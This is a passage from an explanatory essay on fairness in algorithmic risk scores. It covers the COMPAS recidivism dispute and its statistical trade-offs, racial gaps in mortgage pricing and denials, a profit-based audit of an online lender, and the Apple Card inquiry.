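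The tax authority stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for complaints, and abandoned it in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law. It then began developing a replacement that could also recommend personal help or a reminder letter. In October 2025 the news site Follow the Money reported that the data protection authority considered more than 50 of the tax authority's other algorithms illegal, but the tax authority called this exaggerated, according to Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025).

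## COMPAS: equal accuracy and unequal errors

COMPAS, probably the best-known risk score in American criminal justice, does not use race, whereas the Dutch benefits model scored applicants partly on their nationality. Yet among defendants in one Florida county who had no later arrest, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that it predicted equally well for both groups. Both claims are largely right, and they can both be true because the two groups had different rearrest rates.

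Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It has 22 scales, according to Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and the two most widely used predict any new offense and a new violent offense. Agencies use the scores in decisions about bail, probation and parole. Some judges also see them at sentencing, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed with conditions in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

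The scores come from a survey of more than 130 questions. Staff usually complete it with defendants within a day of their being jailed, and take some answers from official records, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). The questions go well beyond the criminal record and include whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends use illegal drugs, according to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016).

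Northpointe kept the exact formula secret, but according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the violence score is a weighted sum of five variables, including age. Each score runs from 1 to 10. COMPAS labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

### What ProPublica counted

The news organization ProPublica tested the scores in Broward County, Florida, which uses them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept those of the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

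The reporters looked for a new arrest within two years, the period used in Northpointe's guide. They left out traffic tickets, some violations of local ordinances and arrests for missing a hearing. New arrests are a flawed measure of new crimes, but both sides of the dispute relied on them.

The main test covered 7,214 people of all races. The reporters counted a medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
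|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| **All** | **3,696** | **2,454** |

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
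| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged with a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. The pattern held when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. For the violence score, with medium scores again counted as flags, the rates were 38% and 18%.

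Differences in age and criminal record explain part of the gap. Chouldechova found that among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap doesn't show that race itself raised anyone's score, because the survey covers much more than those four facts.

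### The reply from Northpointe and other researchers

Northpointe's researchers took the decision-maker's perspective and asked how often people with a given score are arrested again. In ProPublica's own counts, 37% of flagged Black defendants were not arrested again, compared with 41% of flagged white defendants. 35% of unflagged Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 29% of unflagged white defendants. By this measure, COMPAS was slightly harder on white defendants.

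The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which reanalyzed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants. The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people by risk, was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. At each level of risk, similar shares of Black and white defendants were arrested again.

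| COMPAS label | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Flores and colleagues found that race did not significantly improve the prediction once they accounted for the score, age and sex. The scores were therefore roughly calibrated. For example, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) report in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that, among defendants in the same data who scored 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

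Flores and colleagues also accused ProPublica of distorting the result by merging the medium and high groups, but their own figures give this complaint little support. When only high scores counted as flags, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, while the false negative rates rose to 62% and 80%. Black defendants therefore still had the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate.

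They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. If so, the objection applies at least as much to Broward County, which used them before trial, as to ProPublica. Their stronger objection was that ProPublica had concluded that the score worked differently by race, based on a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

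COMPAS was not calibrated between men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge who read a woman's high score the same way as a man's would have overestimated her risk.

### A mistake in the data

Three years later, Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, found that ProPublica had made a mistake in selecting the 7,214 people. The reporters collected records up to April 1, 2016, so they had two full years of records only for people assessed by April 1, 2014. They applied that cutoff to people with no new arrest but kept people assessed later in 2014 who had been arrested again, which added 998 people to the rearrested group.

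Removing them lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table shows what Barenstein found for each race.

| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

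The false positive rates could not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest. The false negative rates barely changed, because the 998 extra people had a similar mix of scores to the others who were arrested again. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds despite its mistake. The correction matters more to anyone using the scores, because only about half of flagged defendants had a new arrest.

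It also makes the predictive values slightly less equal, widening the gap between Black and white defendants from 4 to 6 percentage points. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues used the same faulty data without noticing the problem. So did many later researchers, who adopted the Broward data as a standard test for fairness methods.

### Why the measures conflict

A calculation connects the false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and positive predictive value (PPV). In a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*, *pN* will be arrested again. The score misses a fraction FNR of them and correctly flags the other *pN* × (1 − FNR).

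PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying this by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing the result by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova used this equation to explain the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica's original counts confirm it.

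| Part of the equation | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1,901/1,795 = 1.059 | 966/1,488 = 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805/1,369 = 0.588 | 349/505 = 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369/1,901 = 0.720 | 505/966 = 0.523 |
| **Product (FPR)** | **0.45** | **0.23** |

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (59%) and FNR (48%) for Black defendants as for white defendants, the false positive rate would still have been 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants.

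A county can equalize any two of the three measures, but the third will then be unequal. In the next table, the rates for white defendants are their actual rates, and the third rate for Black defendants is calculated from the equation.

| Equal for both groups | Unequal measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | False positive rate | 38% | 23% |
| PPV and FPR | False negative rate | 68% | 48% |
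| FPR and FNR | Positive predictive value | 70% | 59% |

Choosing the second row would mean missing about two-thirds of the Black defendants who are later arrested again. Chouldechova suggests that the third row may be the best choice in some cases, because it equalizes both kinds of error. A county could get close to it by setting a higher score threshold for flagging Black defendants than for white defendants. Flagged Black defendants would then have a higher risk of a new arrest than flagged white defendants.

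There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, all three measures can be equal too. If no flag is wrong, PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on a cutoff. A risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: the score is calibrated within each group, future offenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-offenders have the same average score in both groups.

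The reason is again simple arithmetic. Treat each score as a probability, and let *y* be the average score of people who will have a new arrest and *x* the average score of those who won't. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members equals the base rate, so

*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which means *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *x* and *y*, the equation can hold for both only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means prediction is perfect. The invented lender in the first section shows the conflict. Its scores were calibrated, but people who would have repaid had an average score of 25.5% in group A and 16.2% in group B.

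Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions, even approximately, only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies equally to a judge who estimates risk without software.

Equal base rates make equal error rates possible but do not guarantee them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. Under a single threshold, that group still had more detentions and a higher false positive rate.

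### The price of equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated the trade-offs of equalizing false positive rates in Broward County. They used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants and counted only arrests for violent crimes within two years. Their own model, trained without race as an input, predicted these arrests slightly better than the COMPAS violence score (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). They then compared several rules that would each detain 30% of defendants.

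The rule that prevented the most violent crime applied one threshold to everyone. It would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for violence, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The researchers then looked for the safest rule that met each of three fairness conditions. "Low-risk" here means below the single threshold.

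| Equal between races | Low-risk people among those detained | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rate | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rate among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Each rule would detain 300 of 1,000 defendants. The rule that equalizes false positive rates would detain about 42 people whom the single threshold would release, and release about 42 riskier people instead.

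Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the safest way to equalize detention rates or false positive rates is to use a different threshold for each race. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Two people with the same risk could then get different decisions because of their race. A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard and, for any given number of detentions, prevents the most violent crime. This is a strong argument for a single threshold if the risk estimates are good.

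The 7% estimate is less certain than the reasoning behind it. It comes from one county, treats all violent crimes as equally harmful, and leaves out the long-term effects of detention on defendants and everyone else. The researchers also selected people by much the same rule as ProPublica, keeping anyone with a new violent arrest but requiring two full years of records from everyone else. The estimate shows that equalizing error rates can reduce public safety, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in other counties.

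### What error rates mean for the people flagged

The single threshold treats defendants with the same estimated risk alike, but it can treat defendants who later behave the same way differently. In Broward County, 45% of Black defendants who were not arrested again were flagged, compared with 23% of white defendants who were not arrested again. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that such people have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

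To measure the harm, Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives flagged people one penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant 12 months in jail and no flag meant none, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants who did not. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants would spend an average of 2.4 months longer in jail.

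This example is hypothetical. ProPublica counted flags, not detentions, and a judge may release someone with a high score. But the example shows why it isn't enough for the score to predict equally well for each group. A group with a higher base rate has more of its innocent members flagged. That rate may partly reflect heavier policing or poverty, and a single threshold passes the effects of those injustices on to people who will commit no crime.

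A defender of the single threshold can reply that changing the cutoff by race doesn't undo any of this. It releases some riskier people and detains some safer ones, and part of the resulting harm falls on crime victims. If most of those victims live in the same neighborhoods as the people released, the policy could hurt the community it was supposed to help.

The mathematics settles part of the dispute. A calibrated score can still be unfair, but when base rates differ between groups, unequal error rates alone do not show that a score is biased. In that case, no redesign can equalize every measure unless the score predicts perfectly.

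Where to set the threshold and whether to accept more crime in order to spread wrongful detention more evenly remain value judgments. Legislators, courts and voters should make them, and can also change the consequences of release and detention. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a county could offer released defendants social services, or supervise people in the community instead of detaining them.

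### Lay people and a formula with two inputs

COMPAS makes many errors, which the argument over how they are distributed can obscure. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of Broward defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and people with no expertise in criminal justice did about as well, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also note in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions matched COMPAS.

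In Barenstein's corrected data, COMPAS was right for 66% of defendants, only slightly better than the 64% for a rule that predicted no new arrest for anyone. This is mostly a reason not to judge a risk score by its overall accuracy, because COMPAS did separate higher-risk people from lower-risk people, which the simpler rule cannot do. ProPublica found that defendants with high scores reoffended at about 3.5 times the rate of those with low scores.

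The comparison with lay people also doesn't mean judges would do as well without a score. The participants saw a brief, uniform summary of each case, while a judge sees a much messier file and may be in a hurry. Flores and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical tools predicted reoffending better than professionals' unaided judgment.

The two-input formula is the more serious challenge to COMPAS. If age and previous convictions predict about as well as a survey of more than 130 questions, a court gains little from a secret formula that defendants cannot check. But a simpler formula would not remove the conflict between fairness measures.

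### Reanalyses from 2025 and 2026

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the idea that making an algorithm fairer must make it less accurate. They first used three statistical methods to compare Black defendants in ProPublica's data with others who had similar recorded characteristics. They estimate that being Black raised a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%, and call this a causal effect.

That conclusion is too strong. COMPAS has no input for race, and the comparison could not account for every answer in the survey. Some of those answers may well be proxies for race, but others may be legitimate predictors of risk, and we cannot tell from the study how much each kind contributes.

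Findings for Hispanic defendants are mixed, which is another reason for caution. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that Hispanic defendants' scores were 5% to 9% higher than those of comparable people, while ProPublica's regression found them less likely than similar white defendants to get a medium or high score. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) is one of the few studies to focus on this group.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained a logistic regression on the data because they did not have COMPAS's formula. Black defendants were about 2.1 times as likely as others to be in the high-risk category in the original data, and about 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. A model can therefore widen a gap in its training data, although this experiment doesn't show that COMPAS did so.

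When the researchers forced the model to classify the groups as high risk at nearly equal rates, its accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others. They argue that this is not a real loss, because the outcome used to measure accuracy is biased. This bias is a good reason to distrust the size of the loss, but it doesn't show that the loss is zero, since nobody has an unbiased record of who committed crimes. The argument is also weaker against the 7% estimate by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, which counts only arrests for violence, which are probably a better proxy for crime.

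Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, studied whether and when defendants were arrested again. They followed 8,690 Black and white defendants from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason or the end of the data. This method avoids ProPublica's selection mistake because it can include people with less than two years of records.

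The researchers found no significant difference between the races among defendants with medium or high scores. Among those with low scores, 23% of Black defendants and 17% of white defendants had a new arrest during the study. This difference became statistically detectable after about nine months. It also appeared when Han and colleagues compared people with exactly the same score from 1 to 4, so it wasn't just because Black defendants were closer to the top of the low-risk range.

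This could mean that a low COMPAS score understated the risk of Black defendants compared with white defendants, the opposite of the bias many readers took from ProPublica's report. The extra arrests may instead have causes that arose after the assessment. Han and colleagues suggest unequal access to housing, jobs and support, and mention that police may have watched some people more closely. Their data cannot separate these explanations, but they do show that the length of a study can determine its conclusion. A study that followed the same people for only six months would have found no significant gap.

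## Loan approval and loan pricing

A judge with a COMPAS score decides whether to release someone, but a lender decides both whether to approve a loan and what interest rate to charge. Lending software estimates how likely the applicant is to default, and the lender uses that estimate in both decisions. The estimate and each decision can go wrong separately. Earnest's use of college default rates allegedly affected both approvals and interest rates.

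Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount when a borrower defaults, and aims for an average return of 5%. Three borrowers each have a true default risk of 5%.

| Borrower | Risk the lender estimates | Interest rate | Average return to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced correctly | 5% | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| Risk overestimated | 8% | 14.1% | 8.4% |
| Charged extra for not shopping around | 5% | 12.0% | 6.4% |

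The borrower in the last row pays more even though the lender judged the risk correctly. That person asked only one lender for an offer, and the lender has learned that such people accept higher rates. The lender can do this without knowing anyone's race, for example by charging more in neighborhoods with few competing lenders. If members of one racial group tend to collect fewer offers, they will pay more than equally risky people from other groups.

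American courts have not accepted this as an excuse. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that courts have recognized only creditworthiness as a business reason for unequal loan terms, and that a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a lender's appeal to "market forces" in 2008. Courts had not yet applied this reasoning to prices set by an algorithm.

### Mortgage rates when someone else bears the risk

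It is hard to show that two borrowers are equally risky, because a lender usually knows more about them than a researcher does. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided this problem by studying American mortgages that are guaranteed against default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders and take on the risk of default. They charge a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages for people with lower scores or small down payments.

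A default costs the lender almost nothing beyond the fee, so the lender has little reason, based on credit risk, to charge one borrower more than another in the same fee bracket. Yet Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other equally risky borrowers, particularly in neighborhoods with many minority residents. They estimated that the higher rates cost these borrowers more than $450 million a year in total.

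On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at online lenders as at traditional ones. It was smaller at online lenders for FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Removing the loan officer removes one source of bias, but it is at least as easy for software as for a person to charge more to borrowers who don't shop around.

The gap is probably small for each borrower. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found an unexplained difference in interest rates of 1 basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers in 2018 and 2019. On a $200,000 loan, that adds $1 to $2 to the monthly payment. Unexplained differences in upfront fees added another $40 and $80, respectively. The national total could still be large, since each basis point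 on $1 trillion of mortgages costs borrowers $100 million a year.

A borrower who pays a higher interest rate may not have a worse deal, because borrowers can pay "points," an upfront charge that lowers the rate. Federal Reserve economists found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 2 to 3 basis points more in interest but also paid fewer points, which offset the difference, according to Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*. A study from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, counted both interest and points and still found that Black borrowers paid more than similar White borrowers. On a $200,000 purchase loan, the difference was $1,583 if the loan was conventional and $542 if the FHA insured it, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*. The offset may therefore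 be incomplete, especially for conventional loans.

A much larger gap develops after the lender has set the price. Among borrowers with loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Black and Hispanic borrowers pay interest rates over 50 basis points higher than White borrowers do, according to *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy*. The main reason is that White borrowers more often refinance or move when rates fall. An audit of the pricing formula would not detect this gap, most of which would remain even if every lender offered everyone the same rate on the day of the loan.

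### Mortgage denials and the missing credit scores

Lenders also refuse Black applicants much more often than White applicants. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes how The Markup examined whether applicants' finances explain the difference. The reporters used 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase mortgages, which the government does not insure. Their regression had 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount, property value, the share of income that goes to debt payments and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

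With the other 16 variables held constant, Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely as White applicants to be denied, Native American applicants 1.7 times, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants 1.5 times, and Latino applicants 1.4 times. In Chicago, Black applicants were 2.5 times as likely as White applicants to be denied.

These numbers are odds ratios, which somewhat overstate the ratio of probabilities. If lenders refuse 10% of White applicants, the odds of refusal are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8, the national result for Black applicants, gives odds of 1 to 5, or a refusal rate of about 17%. The gap is then roughly 7 percentage points.

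The lending industry objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories. Lenders report the scores to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which removes them from the public data to protect applicants' privacy. Suppose a lender refuses 5% of applicants with high scores and 25% of those with low scores, whatever their race. If 20% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants have low scores, the lender will refuse 9% of White applicants and 14% of Black applicants. A researcher who can't see the scores will find an unexplained gap of 5 percentage points, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

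For the most common type of conventional mortgage, the median credit score was 724 among Black applicants and 759 among White applicants. Lenders also cited credit history in 33% of their refusals of Black applicants and 21% of their refusals of White applicants. Fairway, one of seven lenders with especially wide gaps in the reporters' analysis, said its own analysis included credit information and found no significant difference between applicants of color and White applicants.

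Julia Angwin, The Markup's editor, agreed in *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) that the credit scores were missing. She replied that the bureau's own analysis still found higher denial rates for people of color when it held credit scores constant, and she asked the bureau to publish the scores in broad bands. She acknowledged that the reporters could not see what Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's underwriting software had recommended. The investigation is therefore evidence about lenders' final decisions, although The Markup blamed "mortgage-approval algorithms" in the headline.

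Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 using the confidential data, including credit scores and the software's recommendations. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The table shows how the gaps shrank as the researchers accounted for more information.

| Held constant | Black–White gap, in points | Hispanic–White gap, in points |
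|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Also credit score, debts, loan size, income, lender and other factors | 2.0 | 1.0 |

For Asian applicants, the remaining gap was 1.4 points. At a White denial rate of 8%, a gap of 2 points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3, well below The Markup's 1.8. Bhutta and colleagues also included refinancing and government-insured loans, but they found similar gaps in each type of loan, so the additional information probably explains most of the difference between the studies.

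The underwriting software does not consider race or neighborhood, but if lenders had simply followed its recommendations, the gap between Black and White applicants would still have been about 9 points. Black applicants had lower incomes, larger debts relative to income, and lower credit scores, all of which the software considers. Most of the gap would therefore exist even if no loan officer treated anyone differently because of race, though this doesn't show that the software's inputs are fair.

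The last 2 points may also reflect missing information. Bhutta and colleagues tested this using the software's recommendations. Among applicants who looked identical in the researchers' data, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants than White ones. Since the software can't use race, the difference must come from facts the researchers couldn't see, such as how much cash an applicant has in reserve. They found almost no such difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so missing information is a weaker explanation for those groups.

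The researchers also compared the 100 largest lenders. They measured each lender's strictness using only its treatment of White applicants, and found that stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for all three minority groups, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.65. The most lenient lenders had almost no gap. Borrowers from stricter lenders also fell behind on payments less often. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that tough standards on unseen risks cause at least part of the gap, and that 2 points overstates the effect of treating people differently by race.

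This evidence is suggestive, but discrimination could produce the same pattern. If every lender refused Black applicants 20% more often than equally qualified White applicants, a lender that refused 5% of White applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and a stricter lender that refused 20% would have a gap of 4. The gap would then rise with strictness even if the two groups did not differ in unseen risk.

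Two other findings are also consistent with unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or unverifiable information, and minority borrowers received poorer service. Applicants who get less help with the paperwork are more likely to submit incomplete applications. But the unexplained gap was no smaller at online lenders, where loan officers have less chance to act on prejudice.

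A gap remains after accounting for credit scores, as The Markup argued, though the industry was right that the missing scores made it look much larger. A study with similarly detailed data from the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants, so lenders' treatment of minority applicants has probably improved a great deal. But Bhutta and colleagues tested only whether lenders treat similar applicants differently, not whether each lending standard is necessary. They note that strict standards may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the risk.

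### Testing a lender by its profits

Comparing repayments with prices avoids some of these problems. The economist Gary Becker proposed that if a lender earns more on loans to one group, it has probably charged that group too much for its risk. In the table of invented borrowers, the lender earned more than 5% on both the person whose risk it overestimated and the person who did not shop around. The test can detect either kind of overcharging but can't distinguish between them.

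Coots and colleagues applied it to 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019. Software alone made every approval and pricing decision. The researchers had each borrower's monthly payments and all the inputs to the lender's risk model, which did not include race or sex. For each group, they calculated the annual return on the loans after defaults and early repayments.

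| Group | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The lender thus charged Black borrowers less, relative to their risk, than other racial groups, and charged women more than men. Average interest rates would have suggested the opposite about race, since Black borrowers paid 20.2% and White borrowers 19.4%.

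In the same data, 13.4% of Black borrowers and 10.7% of White borrowers defaulted. A lender that applies one standard to everyone can produce such a difference, so it does not by itself show that the lender was more lenient with Black applicants. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's default risk correctly and approves everyone with a risk below 10%. If most approved members of group A have a risk near 8% and most approved members of group B have a risk near 4%, group A will default about twice as often. Returns are more informative than default rates because accurate pricing compensates the lender for the extra defaults.

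This holds only if the lender wants the same return from everyone. The lender in the study sought higher returns on riskier loans, so it could have intended to earn less from a group of unusually safe borrowers. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the lender's profit targets for them were among the highest, so its attitude to risk should have made their loans more profitable rather than less.

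Returns on loans to Black borrowers and men could also be lower because these groups shopped around and accepted only the best offers. Coots and colleagues used a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. Estimated returns were still lower for both groups. This makes the shopping explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the estimate extrapolates from people who took loans to people who turned them down.

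### Adding race and sex to the risk model

The remaining explanation was that the lender had misjudged the groups' risk. The lender withheld its scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model with the same inputs. That model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The lender's own model appears to have made the same errors, because among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

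No single cause is certain. Two people with the same income and debts may differ in whether relatives can help them through a bad month, which credit files don't record. Noisy credit records are another possible cause, since Blattner and Nelson showed that they can make groups with the same score default at different rates.

Adding race and sex to the inputs corrected the errors. A model given an applicant's sex can learn that women default less often than men with the same finances, and lower women's estimated risk. The researchers estimated how the lender's decisions would change.

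| Group | Change in approval rate, in points | Change in average interest rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | about +1 | about 0 |
| Women | +1.5 | about 0 |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |

Lenders can't legally make this change, because it would mean treating applicants differently by race and sex. It would also help women while making credit scarcer and more expensive for Black applicants. Someone who wants the model to account for women being safer borrowers than it predicts needs a reason not to apply the same argument to race. One possible reason is that higher default rates among Black borrowers may result from past discrimination, but that argument is about who should bear the cost, not whether the prediction is accurate.

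The correction barely changed how well the model ranked people by risk, raising its AUC from 0.665 to 0.667. A developer who looked only at AUC would see no reason to investigate further.

The audit covers only people who received loans, so it provides evidence about pricing but little about approvals. If the lender had refused some creditworthy Black applicants at random and charged the rest fairly, its loans to Black borrowers would have been as profitable as its other loans, and the test would not have detected the discrimination.

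The lender also had no record of anyone's race or sex, so it inferred race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. Mistakes in these inferences put some people in the wrong group, so the true gaps between groups may be larger. The results come from one lender, and its three-year loans ran through the pandemic, which may have affected some groups' repayments more than others'.

These results do not contradict the finding that Black borrowers pay too much for mortgages. When Fannie Mae guarantees a loan, the lender loses little by misjudging the borrower's risk, and a gap in rates more likely reflects what borrowers will accept. The lender bears the losses on an unsecured personal loan, so errors in its risk model directly affect its profits.

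### Who gains from machine learning

A model that is better at separating safe from risky borrowers leaves some of them worse off, even if errors in estimating risk had made the old prices unfair. Suppose an old model estimates a 2% default risk for each of two people, and a new one correctly estimates 1% for the first and 3% for the second. The average is the same, but the first person now qualifies for a lower rate and the second has to pay more.

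In *Predictably Unequal?* (2020), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used data on 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to compare how borrowers fare under logistic regression and under a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Neither model used race. The random forest predicted default better, and about 65% of White and Asian borrowers had a lower estimated risk under it than under logistic regression, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

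The random forest's better predictions came mostly from its ability to capture more complicated relationships between finances and default. It was also better than the older logistic regression at identifying Black and Hispanic borrowers from other inputs, which could have led it to penalize them for their race. But adding race directly to the logistic regression gave less than a tenth of the total improvement in prediction. Groups whose finances vary more can lose out under the more flexible model even when race itself doesn't help predict default.

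Fuster and colleagues then estimated what competing lenders would do with each model. The rates in the table are relative to the average mortgage rate at the time.

| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Black applicants approved | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| Average rate for White borrowers, in points | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| Average rate for Black borrowers, in points | +0.022 | +0.060 |

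Machine learning narrowed the approval gap slightly, from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points, and widened the gap in interest rates from about 10 to 15 basis points. Average rates changed partly because lenders now approve riskier people at high interest rates. A person who gets a costly mortgage instead of a refusal may be better off.

These simulations model a simplified market, based on borrowers who had received mortgages from earlier lenders. They show that approval and price can move in opposite directions, so a lender that tests only one could miss a change in the other.

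### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, set the limits with software, and its customer service agent could not explain the difference. Many people took the complaints as evidence of a sexist algorithm.

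The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's banking regulator, published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021. It analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either through deliberate treatment or disparate impact.

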